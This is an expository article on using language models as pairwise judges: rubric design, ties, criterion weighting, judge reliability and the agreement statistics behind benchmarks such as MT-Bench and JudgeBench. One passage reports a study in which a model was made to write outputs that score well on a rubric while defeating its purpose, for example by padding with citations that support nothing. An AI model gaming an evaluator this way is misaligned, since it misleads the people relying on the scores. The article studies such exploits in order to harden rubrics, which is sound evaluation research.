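Even when each criterion is scored correctly, missing weights can leave it unclear which output is better. Pan and colleagues give the example of a rubric for answers to "How can I get to campus?" One output names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks one way and stays within twelve words. Each clearly satisfies two of the four criteria. The first output wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the two criteria it meets carry 70% of the weight, and loses by the same margin if the other two do.

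Model judges often settle conflicts between criteria without disclosing how. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, 400 cases in which criteria conflicted and the rubric didn't specify how to trade them off. In 29.8% of cases, it named a winner without stating the trade-off it had relied on. Six smaller models received exact scores on each criterion and were told to leave conflicts undecided. They still made 577 choices that stayed the same when the outputs swapped order, and every one favored the output that won on more criteria. These choices in effect weighted every criterion equally, a substantive assumption that the evaluator never made.

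The words in a rubric can also be open to interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points to terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which political and theoretical traditions understand differently, so a judge has to adopt one reading to apply them. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes vagueness, which comes from loosely defined criteria, from ambiguity, which comes from missing context. A sharper definition helps with vagueness, and information about the user or the task helps with ambiguity.

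### Overall preference as the standard

Many researchers would say that people's overall preference is itself the standard. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the "gold standard" for assessing preferences, and they regard those preferences as a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness. One good reason for this view is that people can weigh accuracy against length in a particular case even if they can't say how much weight they give each. Another is that visitors to Arena compare answers to their own questions, so they know the intent that an outside judge would have to guess.

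Preferences vary from person to person. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 cases of disagreement from each of two datasets. In some cases, annotators had read the task differently, and both outputs answered a valid reading. In others, they had different tastes in length or format. Annotators often favor longer outputs on average, but individuals frequently disagreed about how much detail they wanted.

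Pan and colleagues found that people also disagree about how outputs score on individual criteria. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which raters score outputs on several criteria and also give an overall verdict, and looked at pairs where the scores favored one output on at least one criterion and the other on none. The output favored by a rater's own scores differed from that rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of cases. With the average of other raters' scores for the same 2,707 comparisons, the figure rose to 28.8%. Agreeing on how to weight the criteria would not remove this disagreement, because people score the same outputs differently.

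Such differences are partly systematic. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between outputs as each of them would. A reward model given no information about the users matched their choices 53% of the time on average, and only 31% for one of them. With profiles inferred from 32 earlier choices per user, the average rose to 76%, close to the 80% with the full profiles. Real people are probably less consistent than invented ones, but the result suggests that a modest number of choices can reveal much of what a person wants.

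Overall preference can therefore serve as a criterion if the evaluator specifies whose preference it is and in what situation, as in "Visitors to Arena preferred this model for the questions they asked in November." Saying only that "people prefer this model" leaves out information that could change the verdict.

### When neither output is better

A judge may call a tie for different reasons. Two outputs can be equally good, as when both give the correct sum and nothing else. They can differ in ways the judge can't detect. Zheng and colleagues say some of their GPT-3.5 pairs were indistinguishable even to people. Both outputs can also be useless, and Malaviya and colleagues' prompt for model judges used one label for "equally good or equally bad." Finally, the criteria can conflict, with no rule for resolving this. Pan and colleagues therefore used separate labels for "equal" and "underdetermined."

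These differences matter when ties are used in calculations. Rating systems for chatbots usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questioned this practice using three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the models' ratings made little difference. A draw therefore often seems to mean that the question was too easy to separate the models. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system.

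Model judges may also pick a winner when people see no difference. In *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, GPT-4o rated as equally fluent only 2.2% of the English–Chinese pairs that human annotators had marked that way.

Chang argues that there is a further possibility, in which neither thing is better but the two are not equally good. Suppose a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of jasmine tea, and a slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better than the first tea. If the coffee and the first tea were equally good, the more fragrant tea would also taste better than the coffee. But it may not, in which case the coffee and the first tea were not equally good. Versions of this argument, known as the small-improvement argument, go back to the 1950s.

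The same can happen with outputs. One wedding toast may be funny and another tender, with neither better than the other. Replacing a clumsy phrase improves the funny toast, but doesn't necessarily make it better than the tender one.

One objection is that either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and the judge can't tell which. Chang answers that this is hard to believe about taste, since you know how both drinks taste to you and have nothing more to find out. Her reply is weaker for questions such as which explanation will teach a student more, where the judge could easily be missing something. Another objection is that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. There may be no fact about which toast is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this objection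 mainly to the philosopher John Broome.

The small-improvement argument alone also leaves open whether the two things can be compared at all. To show that they can, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks the small difference between one sculptor and the next can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable to Michelangelo too. If neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that this relation makes typical hard choices hard.

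Giving each output a single score leaves no room for parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Counting an undecided pair as half a win for each output also treats them as equal. An evaluator can check whether they are by slightly improving one and repeating the comparison. If the outputs were equal, the improved one should now win. If the judge still can't choose, the outputs may not have been equal, or the judge may have missed the improvement. The evaluator can rule out the second explanation by having the judge compare the improved version with the original.

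## How is a criterion written, and does the judge follow it?

When neither of two outputs is clearly better overall, one can still be clearly better in one respect. Suppose a customer asks an electronics store for a refund on headphones they bought 40 days ago because one side has stopped working. The store refunds electronics for 30 days, then repairs or replaces faulty ones for free for the rest of the first year. Two models each draft a reply.

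One reply is warm: "I'm so sorry about your headphones, and thank you for telling us. You're within our 60-day return window, so just send them back and we'll refund you in full."

The other is plain: "Refunds on electronics end after 30 days. Your headphones are under warranty for a year, so we will repair or replace them free."

| Criterion | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Plain reply | Wide, because the warm reply promises a refund the store doesn't give |
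| Brevity | Plain reply | Narrow, at 23 words to 29 |
| Tone | Warm reply | Clear, because only the warm reply apologizes and thanks the customer |

The judge can assess accuracy only if its prompt includes the store's policy, and even then a loose criterion may not be enough. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) warn in *PReMISE* that a judge told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may still rate a well-written one highly even if the 60-day return window it promises doesn't exist.

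### From "more helpful" to a usable criterion

"Which reply is more helpful?" could go either way. The customer would probably prefer the warm reply today and the plain one next week, after the store has refused the refund. An evaluator can remove most of the doubt by naming the reader, the purpose, what outranks what, and what to ignore:

> The reader is a customer with a faulty product. Choose the reply that makes it clearer what the store will do for them. A reply that misstates the store's policy loses to one that states it correctly. If both are correct, or both are wrong, and they are equally clear, prefer the warmer one. Ignore length and formatting.

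Under this criterion the plain reply wins, mainly because of the sentence about misstating the policy. Without that sentence, the judge would have to decide how much warmth makes up for a false promise.

Roy and colleagues compiled a list of seven standard repairs for weak criteria. They wrote them for scoring one output at a time, but most carry over to comparisons. Five of them look like this:

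| Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Say when the criterion applies | The response provides complete code | Same, but the score is 0 if the user didn't ask for code |
| Say what earns no credit | The response is well organized | Same, but headings and bullet points that add no meaning don't count |
| Limit the score for a serious flaw | 1 to 5 for factual accuracy | Same, but at most 2 if any claim is verifiably false |
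| Describe something observable | Shows good reasoning | States its assumptions, shows the steps, and draws conclusions that follow |
| Make one quality a precondition | The average of several scores | Same, but at most 2 unless correctness scores at least 3 |

The other two repairs are to split a criterion that covers several qualities and to warn the judge about a known trick, such as citing papers without discussing their content. Repaired criteria had to stay under 150 words, with no more than two clauses about what earns no credit.

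To test the repairs, Roy and colleagues had one model write outputs that would score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A second model checked whether the high-scoring outputs did defeat that purpose. The success rate of these attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0% after the repairs, and agreement between judges hardly changed. In a sample of 42 outputs, people agreed with only 73% of the exploits the second model flagged.

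Before the repairs, Roy and colleagues' fairly concrete criteria were easier to exploit than a set of four broad ones, which attackers beat 33% of the time. Roy and colleagues suggest that a concrete criterion gives an attacker a clearer target. For example, if a criterion rewards claims based on evidence, an attacker can add citations that don't support anything. A clause stating what earns no credit is therefore most useful in a criterion that is already specific.

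### One sentence, a rubric or a reference answer

A criterion can take several forms, which differ in how much they leave to the judge and how much work they take to write:

| Form | For the headphones complaint | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Prefer the reply that states the refund policy correctly | Says nothing about replies that are equally correct |
| Reusable rubric | Correct policy, clear next step and courteous tone, for every complaint | Some items won't apply to a given complaint |
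| Rubric for one input | Says the 30 days have passed and offers free repair or replacement | Someone has to write one for each complaint |
| Reference answer | A reply written by an experienced employee | Good replies can differ from it |

An evaluator using a reusable rubric has to choose how general its items should be. Roy and colleagues checked how many items in existing rubrics applied to a typical input from one dataset. In a rubric of four broad items, 82% applied, compared with only 3% in a rubric of 20 very narrow items, which is less than one item per input.

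A rubric for a single input can be more exact, but writing thousands by hand is impractical, so evaluators usually have a model write them. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) did this for pairs of computer programs, and showed the model both programs before it wrote the criteria. One example suggests a risk in this. The task was to write a program that draws a pattern called Rule 30 as text, and only one of the two programs used color. When the judge compared them overall, it treated the color as needless complexity and chose the other program. But when a model first wrote a list of criteria, the list included effective use of color, which only the program with color could win. The judge also awarded that program the criterion of letting the user change settings while it ran, although neither program allowed this.

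An evaluator can avoid such criteria by having the model write the rubric from the input alone, but the rubric may then miss a difference that matters between the two outputs.

A reference answer works best when the criterion is accuracy and the question has one right answer, as in the math problems that Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4. It is less useful for judging tone, because the reference is only one of many good replies.

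### Combining verdicts on several criteria

An evaluator who asks for a verdict on each criterion needs a rule for combining the verdicts, and the simplest is to count wins. If a plain reply wins on accuracy and brevity and a warm reply wins on tone, the plain reply wins 2–1. But if the evaluator splits tone into apology, thanks and warmth, the warm reply wins 3–2, although neither reply has changed. Counting gives more weight to qualities that the evaluator splits into more criteria.

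Weights can prevent this, because the three tone items can share the weight that tone had before. But weights can also change the winner, as they did with the two answers about antibiotics. With enough weight on tone, the warm reply wins even though it makes a false promise. If that should never happen, the evaluator needs a strict priority, such as the sentence about policy in the criterion above.

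The evaluator can also show the judge all the separate verdicts and ask for a final overall judgment. Li and colleagues chose this because a large gap in correctness may outweigh several small advantages in style, and a count of verdicts doesn't reflect that. However, this again hides how much weight the judge gives each criterion.

They compared the three rules on BigCodeReward, a dataset of coding tasks in which people chose between two solutions. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, checked each solution separately against a rubric written by a model. With a simple rubric, its verdict matched people's choice 47.5% of the time with equal weights, 49.6% with weights set by the model, and 50.3% with a final overall judgment. With a more refined rubric, the model's weights did best, at about 55%. The final judgment reached 53.3% with one prompt wording and 51.2% with another, and the lower figure was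 no better than equal weights. No rule was best with both rubrics, so an evaluator should try more than one.

### Do judges obey the criterion?

To find out whether a judge follows a criterion, an evaluator can change the criterion and see whether the verdict changes with it. Pitis and colleagues built their dataset of opposing contexts for this purpose. A judge that ignores the context gets one verdict right and the other wrong. In one version of the dataset the context is a criterion in a single sentence. In the other it is a scenario, a short description of who is asking and why. Accuracy on the test pairs was as follows:

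| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 50.3% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% or 50.0% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral (7B), trained on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 pairs) | – | 97% | 95% |

The judges clearly used the criterion, but all except the one trained on such pairs made more mistakes than people did, even though the pairs were meant to be easy. The untrained judges also did much worse when given a scenario instead of a criterion, while people did almost as well. An evaluator who knows what the user needs should therefore state the criterion that follows from it, such as "Prefer the essay with nutritional facts," instead of a scenario such as "The user is writing for a nutrition class."

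The accuracies in the table are probably higher than an evaluator would see in practice. Pitis and colleagues also tested models on a dataset whose contexts were system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Its creators hadn't designed the pairs to reverse so cleanly. On this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo reached 64.0%, and even the specially trained model reached only 78.7%.

Pitis and colleagues then tested a criterion that conflicts with a judge's usual habits. They told the judges that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with 72% of human choices on a sample from Chatbot Arena, so reversing every verdict would have lowered agreement to 28%. It fell only to 39%. The instruction hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which agreed with the original labels on another dataset 88% of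 the time without it and 87% with it. Pitis and colleagues conclude that models benefit from added context but don't fully take it into account.

These models are from 2024, and all except Prometheus-2 scored each output separately; the researchers then compared the scores. Newer judges may follow instructions better, but in Pan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, small models still picked a winner when criteria conflicted, despite being told to leave such cases undecided.

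### Why a rubric can lower accuracy

A judge can follow a rubric closely and still match people's choices less often than a judge without one. Li and colleagues' results on 3,785 pairs of coding solutions show how large the difference can be:

| Method | Match with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Check each solution against a simple rubric | 47.5–50.3% |
| Check each solution against a refined rubric | 51.2–55.0% |
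| One overall comparison, no rubric | 60.4% |
| Compare the solutions on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Full method | 66.3% |

People chose the first solution in 45.0% of these pairs, chose the second in 43.4%, and rated the rest as ties. A judge that always answered "first" would have matched them 45% of the time, so the weakest rubric method barely did better than this baseline.

Part of the problem is that the judge gave each solution a yes or no on each criterion in the rubric. If two web pages both have a working menu, both get a yes, even if one menu is much easier to use. When the judge instead compared the solutions directly on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%. The closest set-ups with separate checks, which also ended in an overall judgment, had reached 51.2% and 53.3%.

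That is only 1.4 points better than a single comparison without a rubric, and each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. It also took far more computation, since the judge considered about 20 criteria per pair.

Most of the further gain came from telling the judge what people care about. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the dataset and compared the judge's verdicts there with people's. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then summarized what the judge tended to miss or overrate, and they added this summary to the prompts. The full method also breaks tied criteria into finer ones and drops verdicts that change when the order of the outputs is swapped. Adding the summary alone to the single overall comparison raised accuracy from 60.4% to 64.4%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. For an evaluator with some human verdicts to learn from, a short note on the judge's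 recurring mistakes may be more worthwhile than a long rubric.

The content of the rubric also affects how often a judge agrees with people. Roy and colleagues gave three judges seven different rubrics and compared the results with four datasets of human choices. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3 matched people 67.8% of the time on average. With a rubric, its agreement ranged from 65.2% to 68.6%, depending on the rubric. For the other two judges as well, some rubrics raised agreement slightly and others lowered it.

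The worst rubric was Roy and colleagues' own first version. They had selected criteria partly by how often outputs differed on them, but people don't necessarily prefer the output that scores higher. Many pairs differ in brevity, for example, but people may prefer the shorter output in only half of them. When they kept only the criteria on which people's preferred outputs usually scored higher, average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. On one dataset, the judge Kimi K2.5 scored 83.6% without a rubric, 71.0% with the first version and 85.2% with the corrected one.

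In all these experiments, "accuracy" means agreement with people's overall preference. If an evaluator wants to know which reply states the refund policy correctly, a verdict that differs from overall preference may be right. A fair test would compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who applied the same criterion.

### Different readings and changing criteria

People may use the same word for different criteria. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, asked 15 practitioners at IBM to write criteria for a model judge. One task was to assess how inclusive an email about an office holiday party was. Some wanted the email to mention Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others wanted it to avoid naming any culture. One took inclusion to be about money and required the gift exchange to stay within $40. An email that lists every holiday would win under the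 first reading and lose under the second, even if the judge followed its instructions both times.

The participants often noticed such gaps only after seeing the judge's results. When they scored outputs one at a time, 37% of their changes made the definition more specific. One participant started by asking for an inclusive email and later added that it should use words like "holiday" and "festive." Another 18% of the changes replaced the judge model instead of the criterion. That can be reasonable if the judge is weak, but an evaluator who keeps switching models may end up with one whose results fit their unstated assumptions.

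Ashktorab and colleagues connect this process with "criteria drift", a term from a 2024 paper by Shankar and colleagues. People need criteria to grade outputs, but their criteria change as they grade. Someone may not think to forbid invented refund policies until they see an output that contains one. Drift is therefore often an improvement. However, verdicts from the beginning and end of a session may rest on different criteria, and the final criterion may fit the outputs the person saw better than it fits new ones.

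### The order of items in a rubric

Reordering the criteria in a rubric can change the scores a judge gives. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score stories and summaries on several criteria in one prompt, and varied the order. In 58 of 60 tests, the score for a criterion depended significantly on its position in the list. For most judges, the average gap between the best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the largest was 0.8.

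The order of the score descriptions also mattered, with some judges favoring whichever score came first and others the last. Xu and colleagues ranked four outputs per input by their scores under one fixed order, then by their average scores over ten orders. The top output changed for 15% to 41% of inputs, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since a fixed order tends to give whole-number scores, which tie more often than averages.

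Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. Three orders gave about 70% of the improvement that ten did, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

Xu and colleagues scored outputs one at a time, so the effect may be larger or smaller when a judge compares two outputs against a list of criteria. Comparing on one criterion at a time avoids the problem of item order, but the order of the outputs still matters. Li and colleagues found that the first solution won 44.4% of the verdicts on individual criteria and the second won 31.5%. After they dropped the verdicts that changed when the solutions were swapped, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%.

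### Testing a criterion on labeled pairs

A small set of pairs that people have judged by hand can reveal most of these problems before an evaluator pays for thousands of verdicts. Ashktorab and colleagues designed their software around this idea. Users enter the results they expect for a few outputs, compare them with the judge's, and apply the criterion to the full dataset once they are satisfied. A more careful version could go as follows:

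1. Collect about 120 pairs from the inputs the evaluation will use. Include some where the criterion conflicts with general appeal, such as a friendly reply that gets the policy wrong.
2. Have two people judge 60 of the pairs separately, using only the written criterion. Where they disagree, ask each of them how they read it.
3. Rewrite the criterion until they read it the same way, then judge all 60 pairs again. The earlier verdicts may rest on a different reading.
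4. Run the judge on these pairs in both orders, once with the criterion and once with only "Which is better?" If the results are the same, either the criterion adds nothing or the judge is ignoring it.
5. Reverse the criterion, for example by asking for the less accurate reply. A judge that obeys should change most of its verdicts. If it doesn't, a clearer wording or a different judge may help.
6. Read the pairs on which the judge and the people still disagree, and repair the criterion. If it has several items, shuffle them and check that the verdicts hold.
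7. Have the same people judge the other 60 pairs with the final wording, and run the judge on them once. These pairs didn't influence the wording, so they give a fairer estimate of how well it will work on new ones.

If the judge matches people on 80% of the last 60 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to expose a criterion that fails badly, but not to choose between two good ones. Comparing two wordings on the same pairs is more informative, because the evaluator can focus on the verdicts that changed. Suppose a new wording changes 12 verdicts, 9 of them for the better. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the evaluator should label more pairs before concluding that the new wording is better. When most pairs have the same winner, Cohen's kappa is a better measure than the raw match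 rate, because it corrects for agreement by chance.

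## How is a judge's verdict checked?

Hand-labeled pairs can show whether a judge follows one criterion in one evaluation. Researchers test a judge model more generally in two ways. They measure how often it picks the output that people prefer, or they give it pairs with one correct and one incorrect output and measure how often it picks the correct one.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that agreement with human choices is poor evidence of a judge's accuracy on hard questions, because people may favor the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. They propose that a judge should look first at whether an output follows the instructions, then at whether it is correct, and only then at style. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the wrong answer "Barcelona" should therefore beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. This ordering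 is itself a criterion for what counts as better, and it suits exam questions more than wedding toasts, where good outputs differ mostly in style.

### Agreement, kappa and repeat reliability

Agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose a person and a model compare the same 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Model: first | Model: second | Model: tie | Total |
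|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: first | 33 | 6 | 1 | 40 |
| Person: second | 6 | 33 | 1 | 40 |
| Person: tie | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 4 | 100 |

They agree on 33 + 33 + 2 pairs, or 68%. Some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa estimates how much by assuming that each of them hands out verdicts at random, but at their usual rates. Both would then say "first" on 0.40 × 0.48 = 19.2% of pairs, "second" on another 19.2%, and "tie" on 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.8%, for a total of 39.2%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

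kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.68 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa can mislead when one label dominates. If two judges both say "first" on 96 pairs out of 100 and disagree on the other four, with each saying "second" on two of them, they agree 96% of the time, but their kappa is slightly below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore omits kappa and reports raw agreement with two alternative corrections. In pairwise comparison, "first" and "second" are only positions, so the evaluator can often fix the problem more simply by shuffling them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the standard software for RewardBench put the better output first in every pair, which gives every judge a kappa of exactly zero. After they randomized the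 positions, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Repeat reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same pairs again. Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges three to five times on each pair and measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can compare more than two sets of verdicts. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. On MT-Bench, alpha ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of zero but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

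High repeat reliability doesn't make a judge accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the first output would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench was among the lowest, and it often favored an output because of its position.

### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench labelers

The best-known evidence that a model can stand in for human judges comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models of the time, and collected about 3,000 votes. These are the results for the opening question of each conversation:

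| Who is compared | All votes | Only votes for a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and the human majority | 67% | 85% |
| One person and the human majority | 81% | 90% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

People usually quote the 85% and the 81%. Both figures leave out ties. The 85% also leaves out pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which the first column counts as ties. These exclusions reduced the number of comparisons between GPT-4 and a person from 1,343 to 859.

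The exclusion raises agreement in two ways. It leaves two possible verdicts instead of three, so random judges agree more often. It also removes many of the close pairs, which are the hardest to agree on. After correcting for the random rates in the table, agreement still rises from about 0.49 with all votes to 0.70 with only votes for a winner, so the easier pairs account for part of the increase.

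Excluding ties can also make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. On a sample of about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time and GPT-4 87%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. With them included, the figures were 54% and 64%. GPT-3.5 reached a consistent verdict less often than GPT-4.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without judging better than a person, as Zheng and colleagues explain. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The judge looks better because it sided with the majority, but two of the people did too. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, compared with 81% between people, therefore doesn't show that it judged better than a person. When each was compared with the majority, one person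 agreed with it 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%.

That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because each person's vote helped decide the majority. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing each person with the combined rating of the others. The scores were for single outputs in software engineering, such as how well a programmer's note explains the reason for a code change. GPT-4's agreement with the combined human rating was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, apparently better than the 0.69 among individual raters. But a rater's agreement with the combined rating of the other five was 0.78, so GPT-4 was slightly behind.

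When the MT-Bench labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasons. The labelers called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of the disagreement therefore concerned pairs where either choice was defensible, or where the labelers had missed something. A persuasive explanation could also have swayed some of them toward a wrong verdict.

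### Pairs with a known answer

JudgeBench avoids human preference altogether. Tan and colleagues built it from existing exam questions, logic puzzles, math competitions and coding contests that came with a way to check answers automatically:

1. GPT-4o answers each question several times.
2. A program marks each answer as correct or incorrect. A second model checks the marking, so that a correct answer in the wrong format doesn't count as an error.
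3. The researchers keep only questions that GPT-4o answered both correctly and incorrectly, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

This produced 350 pairs. One model wrote both answers in each pair, so their styles are similar and a judge can't simply favor the better-sounding model. The questions were also difficult but not impossible for GPT-4o.

Tan and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 80.9%. A judge that tossed a new coin for each order would get both verdicts right only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o did better than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe its result as just slightly better than random guessing.

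A judge's accuracy on JudgeBench pairs was usually close to the share of the questions it could solve itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge and 64.6% as a solver. The two figures could differ more within a single subject. On coding problems, it solved 88% but picked the correct program only 64% of the time, although there were just 42 such pairs. A high JudgeBench score therefore partly reflects the judge's knowledge of the material, and is little evidence of how it would weigh tone against detail.

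GPT-4o was at some disadvantage as a judge because it had also written the answers. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. However, GPT-4o scored 53.9% on the new set, no better than on the set built from its own answers.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues put both kinds of test side by side. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 MT-Bench pairs with human votes, the 350 JudgeBench pairs and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. With repeats and order swaps, this came to about 541,000 judgments. All judges had the same comparison prompt, and the researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it. Five of the judges show the pattern:

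| Judge | Released | MT-Bench agreement | JudgeBench accuracy | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores less than two points higher than GPT-4o on agreement with people in MT-Bench, but almost 30 points higher on accuracy in JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B does about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, but picks the wrong answer a third of the time on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.

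The JudgeBench figures aren't comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, who required the right verdict in both orders. Some verdicts also seem to be missing, since no whole number of correct verdicts out of 350 gives 96.4%. The improvement from GPT-4o to Gemini is still large, though. Their kappas were 0.31 and 0.84, which would mean accuracies of about 65% and 92% on evenly balanced pairs.

### The gap between agreement and kappa

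On MT-Bench, kappa was 0.34 to 0.41 lower than agreement for every judge. GPT-4o, for example, had an agreement of 0.832 and a kappa of 0.451. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels.

The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. With chance agreement of one third, observed agreement of 0.832 gives a kappa of 0.75. A kappa of 0.451 would require chance agreement of 69%. With two labels, the people and the judge would each have to favor the same position, picking it about 81% of the time, but the paper describes the labels as balanced.

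A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. The paper's definition of agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. In the invented table of 100 pairs, for example, the person picked a winner in 80, and the model agrees on 66 of those, or 82.5%. Kappa is 0.47 for all 100 pairs, 35 points lower, but 0.66 for the 80 pairs with a winner. About half of the gap therefore comes from correcting for chance, and the rest comes from including the ties.

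The low kappas still show that judges often pick a winner where people see none. They don't mean that 85% agreement on clear pairs is really 48%, because agreement and kappa can be compared fairly only when both cover the same pairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a study that measured both on the same pairs and found an agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

### Why agreement stopped rising

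Judges' scores on MT-Bench may have plateaued because people disagree too much for any judge to score much higher. The 81% agreement between labelers sets a rough limit. Suppose that in every pair the same share of people, *p*, prefers the more popular output. Two people then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 81% when *p* is about 89%. Even a judge that always chose the more popular output would agree with a random person only 89% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 81%. The actual limit is probably between 81% and 89%. The 21 judges scored between 79% and 85%, and GPT-4o was already close to the limit.

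This calculation doesn't show whether people disagree because "better" is unclear or because they make mistakes. Evidence from other tasks suggests that unclear criteria matter more. In *MKA* (2026), people marked professional work against explicit pass-or-fail criteria and agreed with one another 99.8% of the time and with a model grader 96.2% of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), experts chose between pieces of work from their own occupation without such criteria, and agreed with one another only 71% of the time and with an automated grader 66% of the time. They spent over an hour on each comparison, so haste can't explain much of the disagreement. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

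Missing information can also lower a judge's agreement with experts. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) compared o3's verdicts on security questions with those of experts. Agreement rose from 80% to over 90% when o3 received reference documents selected by experts.

Another possible reason is that the outputs are old. Answers from 2023 contain mistakes that GPT-4o could already spot, so a stronger judge can do little better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Many MT-Bench pairs are unequal, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B.

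But judges don't agree with people more often on newer outputs. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users uploaded their own data and chose between two reports that AI agents wrote about it. Three recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, agreed with the users on 66% to 67% of 500 pairs. Sun and colleagues don't say how often two users would agree, so we don't know how much agreement to expect from a judge at best. In tests by He and colleagues on older material, the newer judges Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original studies' best judges in at most four of nine comparisons.

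Unclear criteria are therefore probably the main reason for the plateau, with old outputs and labeling errors contributing. If so, a stronger model won't help much unless the evaluator defines "better".

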